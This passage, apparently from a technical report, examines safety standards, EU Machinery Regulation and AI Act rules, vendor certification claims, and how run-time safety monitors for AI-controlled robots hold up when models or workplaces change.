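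ISO approved work on ISO 25785-1 in May 2025, on a 36-month schedule. According to ZDNet Korea, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. The industry could not agree on what counts as a humanoid, so the standard will cover any industrial mobile robot that may fall over without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. Until it is published, makers of these robots have no dedicated standard to certify against.

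ASTM F3269 is the only standard in the table written specifically for run-time assurance. It describes how to keep an aircraft within safe limits when it contains functions too complex to verify. A robot maker could adopt the same structure but would still have to meet the machinery standards.

### European law after the 2026 amendments

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. According to a European Parliament summary, a notified body must assess the design of products in six categories. A notified body is an independent assessor authorised by a member state. Two of the categories concern machine learning. One covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". The other covers machines with such systems built in.

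Whether a learned component falls into these categories depends on what it is for. A VLA that only moves cups doesn't perform a safety function, but a neural network that detects people for the monitor does. A designer who keeps machine learning out of the monitor and the fallback can therefore probably avoid both categories.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear, because the regulation does not define it (Cristal Standards, 2025) and most deployed models stop learning before they are sold. *UK Machinery Legislation* (Gowling WLG, 2026) interprets the rule broadly, as requiring a notified body for any machine learning in a safety function. It adds that such a machine must stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves. A verified monitor could enforce those limits.

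Four industry associations cited this uncertainty when they asked for a delay of at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that independent assessment is crucial for machines whose safety depends on AI. The associations dropped the request in an updated paper in March 2026, without giving a reason.

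*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of the additional duties that the AI Act would have imposed for high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents.

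In practice, a manufacturer should not have to assess a safety component under one law and then the complete machine under the other, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation. Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves workers without equivalent protection until 2028. It describes a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The AI Act's separate record-keeping duty no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Machinery Regulation itself requires software-based safety systems to be able to record data on their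 safety-related decisions and sets a one-year retention period. The 2026 amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for other high-risk products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would fall behind those products only if the Commission's new requirements were late or weaker.

The amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. It now covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The second condition might include a VLA that moves a heavy arm, but the definition doesn't make clear whether it applies when a monitor is meant to intervene. The manufacturer could argue that a VLA failure endangers nobody because the monitor would stop the arm. A regulator could reply that the monitor's guarantee depends on sensors and brakes that may also fail.

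### What companies say they have certified

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces what the company calls the first fast industrial arm certified to work without a fence. The arm can move at up to 10 m/s. It detects moving objects within its range and adjusts its speed. The company says all 47 of the arm's safety functions meet PL d, and that the testing company SGS Fimko certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1.

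The announcement doesn't list the 47 functions or name the editions of the standards. It advertises "Physical AI" but doesn't specify whether any certified function contains a learned component. The object detection is "range-based", which suggests that it measures distances, and a system can do that without recognising what the object is. The certificate is therefore not evidence that a neural network has met PL d.

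NVIDIA makes claims about components. Its Halos for Robotics combines a computer, IGX Thor, with safety software. NVIDIA describes a small processor in the computer, physically separate from the main one, as "SIL 3 capable". SIL 3 is a level in another standard, IEC 61508, and allows between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. "Capable" means that a designer may use the processor in a function of that level, but the complete function, including sensors, software and brakes, still has to meet it.

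The same applies to the operating system, which NVIDIA says is certified to automotive safety standards. NVIDIA also says its robotics middleware, the software that connects a robot's programs, is not yet available for safety applications.

According to NVIDIA, Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, "is incorporating" the computer and software into its system for detecting people. This describes development work, not a certified detector. If the detector uses a neural network, certifying the hardware can show that the network runs as intended, but not that it recognises a person crouching behind a pallet. NVIDIA also helps lead the groups that write IEC 61508 and TS 22440. Companies often take part in standards work, but here NVIDIA is helping to write the rules by which others will judge its products.

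### Which evidence survives an update

Robot makers retrain their models often, and a three-million-hour test of the whole robot would have to start again after each retraining. Run-time assurance avoids much of this retesting by basing the safety claim on parts that change less often.

| What changes | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Proofs of the monitor and fallback; brake tests | Limits on its commands; how often the monitor intervenes; task success |
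| Robot body or load | The general proof of the switching rule | Robot model; recoverable set; brake tests; contact forces |
| Workplace | Proofs; most hardware failure rates | Sensor errors; floor grip; assumptions about people and obstacles |
| Monitor's software or computer | Brake tests; robot model | Timing; memory protection; match between program and proof |

The first row holds only if the monitor is independent of the learned controller. ProbGuard and the attention-guided filter of Park and colleagues don't meet this condition. Even an independent monitor can be affected if the new controller makes the robot carry boxes higher than before, so that they block the scanner's view.

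Even a small change to the robot's body can matter. If a heavier load makes the robot brake more slowly, a monitor running the same program will intervene too late unless someone updates the braking rate it uses.

A change of workplace is the easiest to overlook because nobody has modified the robot. A scanner tested in a warehouse may miss a glass door in a hospital, and the proof would not reveal this. The operational design domain should therefore list conditions such as glass doors, and the operator should check them before moving the robot.

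Under the Machinery Regulation's own test, a modification after sale is "substantial" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A planned update to the VLA that leaves the monitor unchanged would normally not be substantial. A manufacturer can prepare for such updates by stating in the original assessment which commands any future controller may issue.

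Customers who retrain the model take on more responsibility. As Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body* explains, a company that fine-tunes a model in a robot or changes its purpose may become the provider under the AI Act and, if the modification is substantial, the manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. For example, a warehouse might fine-tune its robot's VLA to handle a new type of box. The safety case may hardly change if the boxes are as light as the old ones. But if they are so tall and heavy that the robot needs a wider base to avoid tipping over when it brakes, the warehouse may have become the manufacturer of a new machine.
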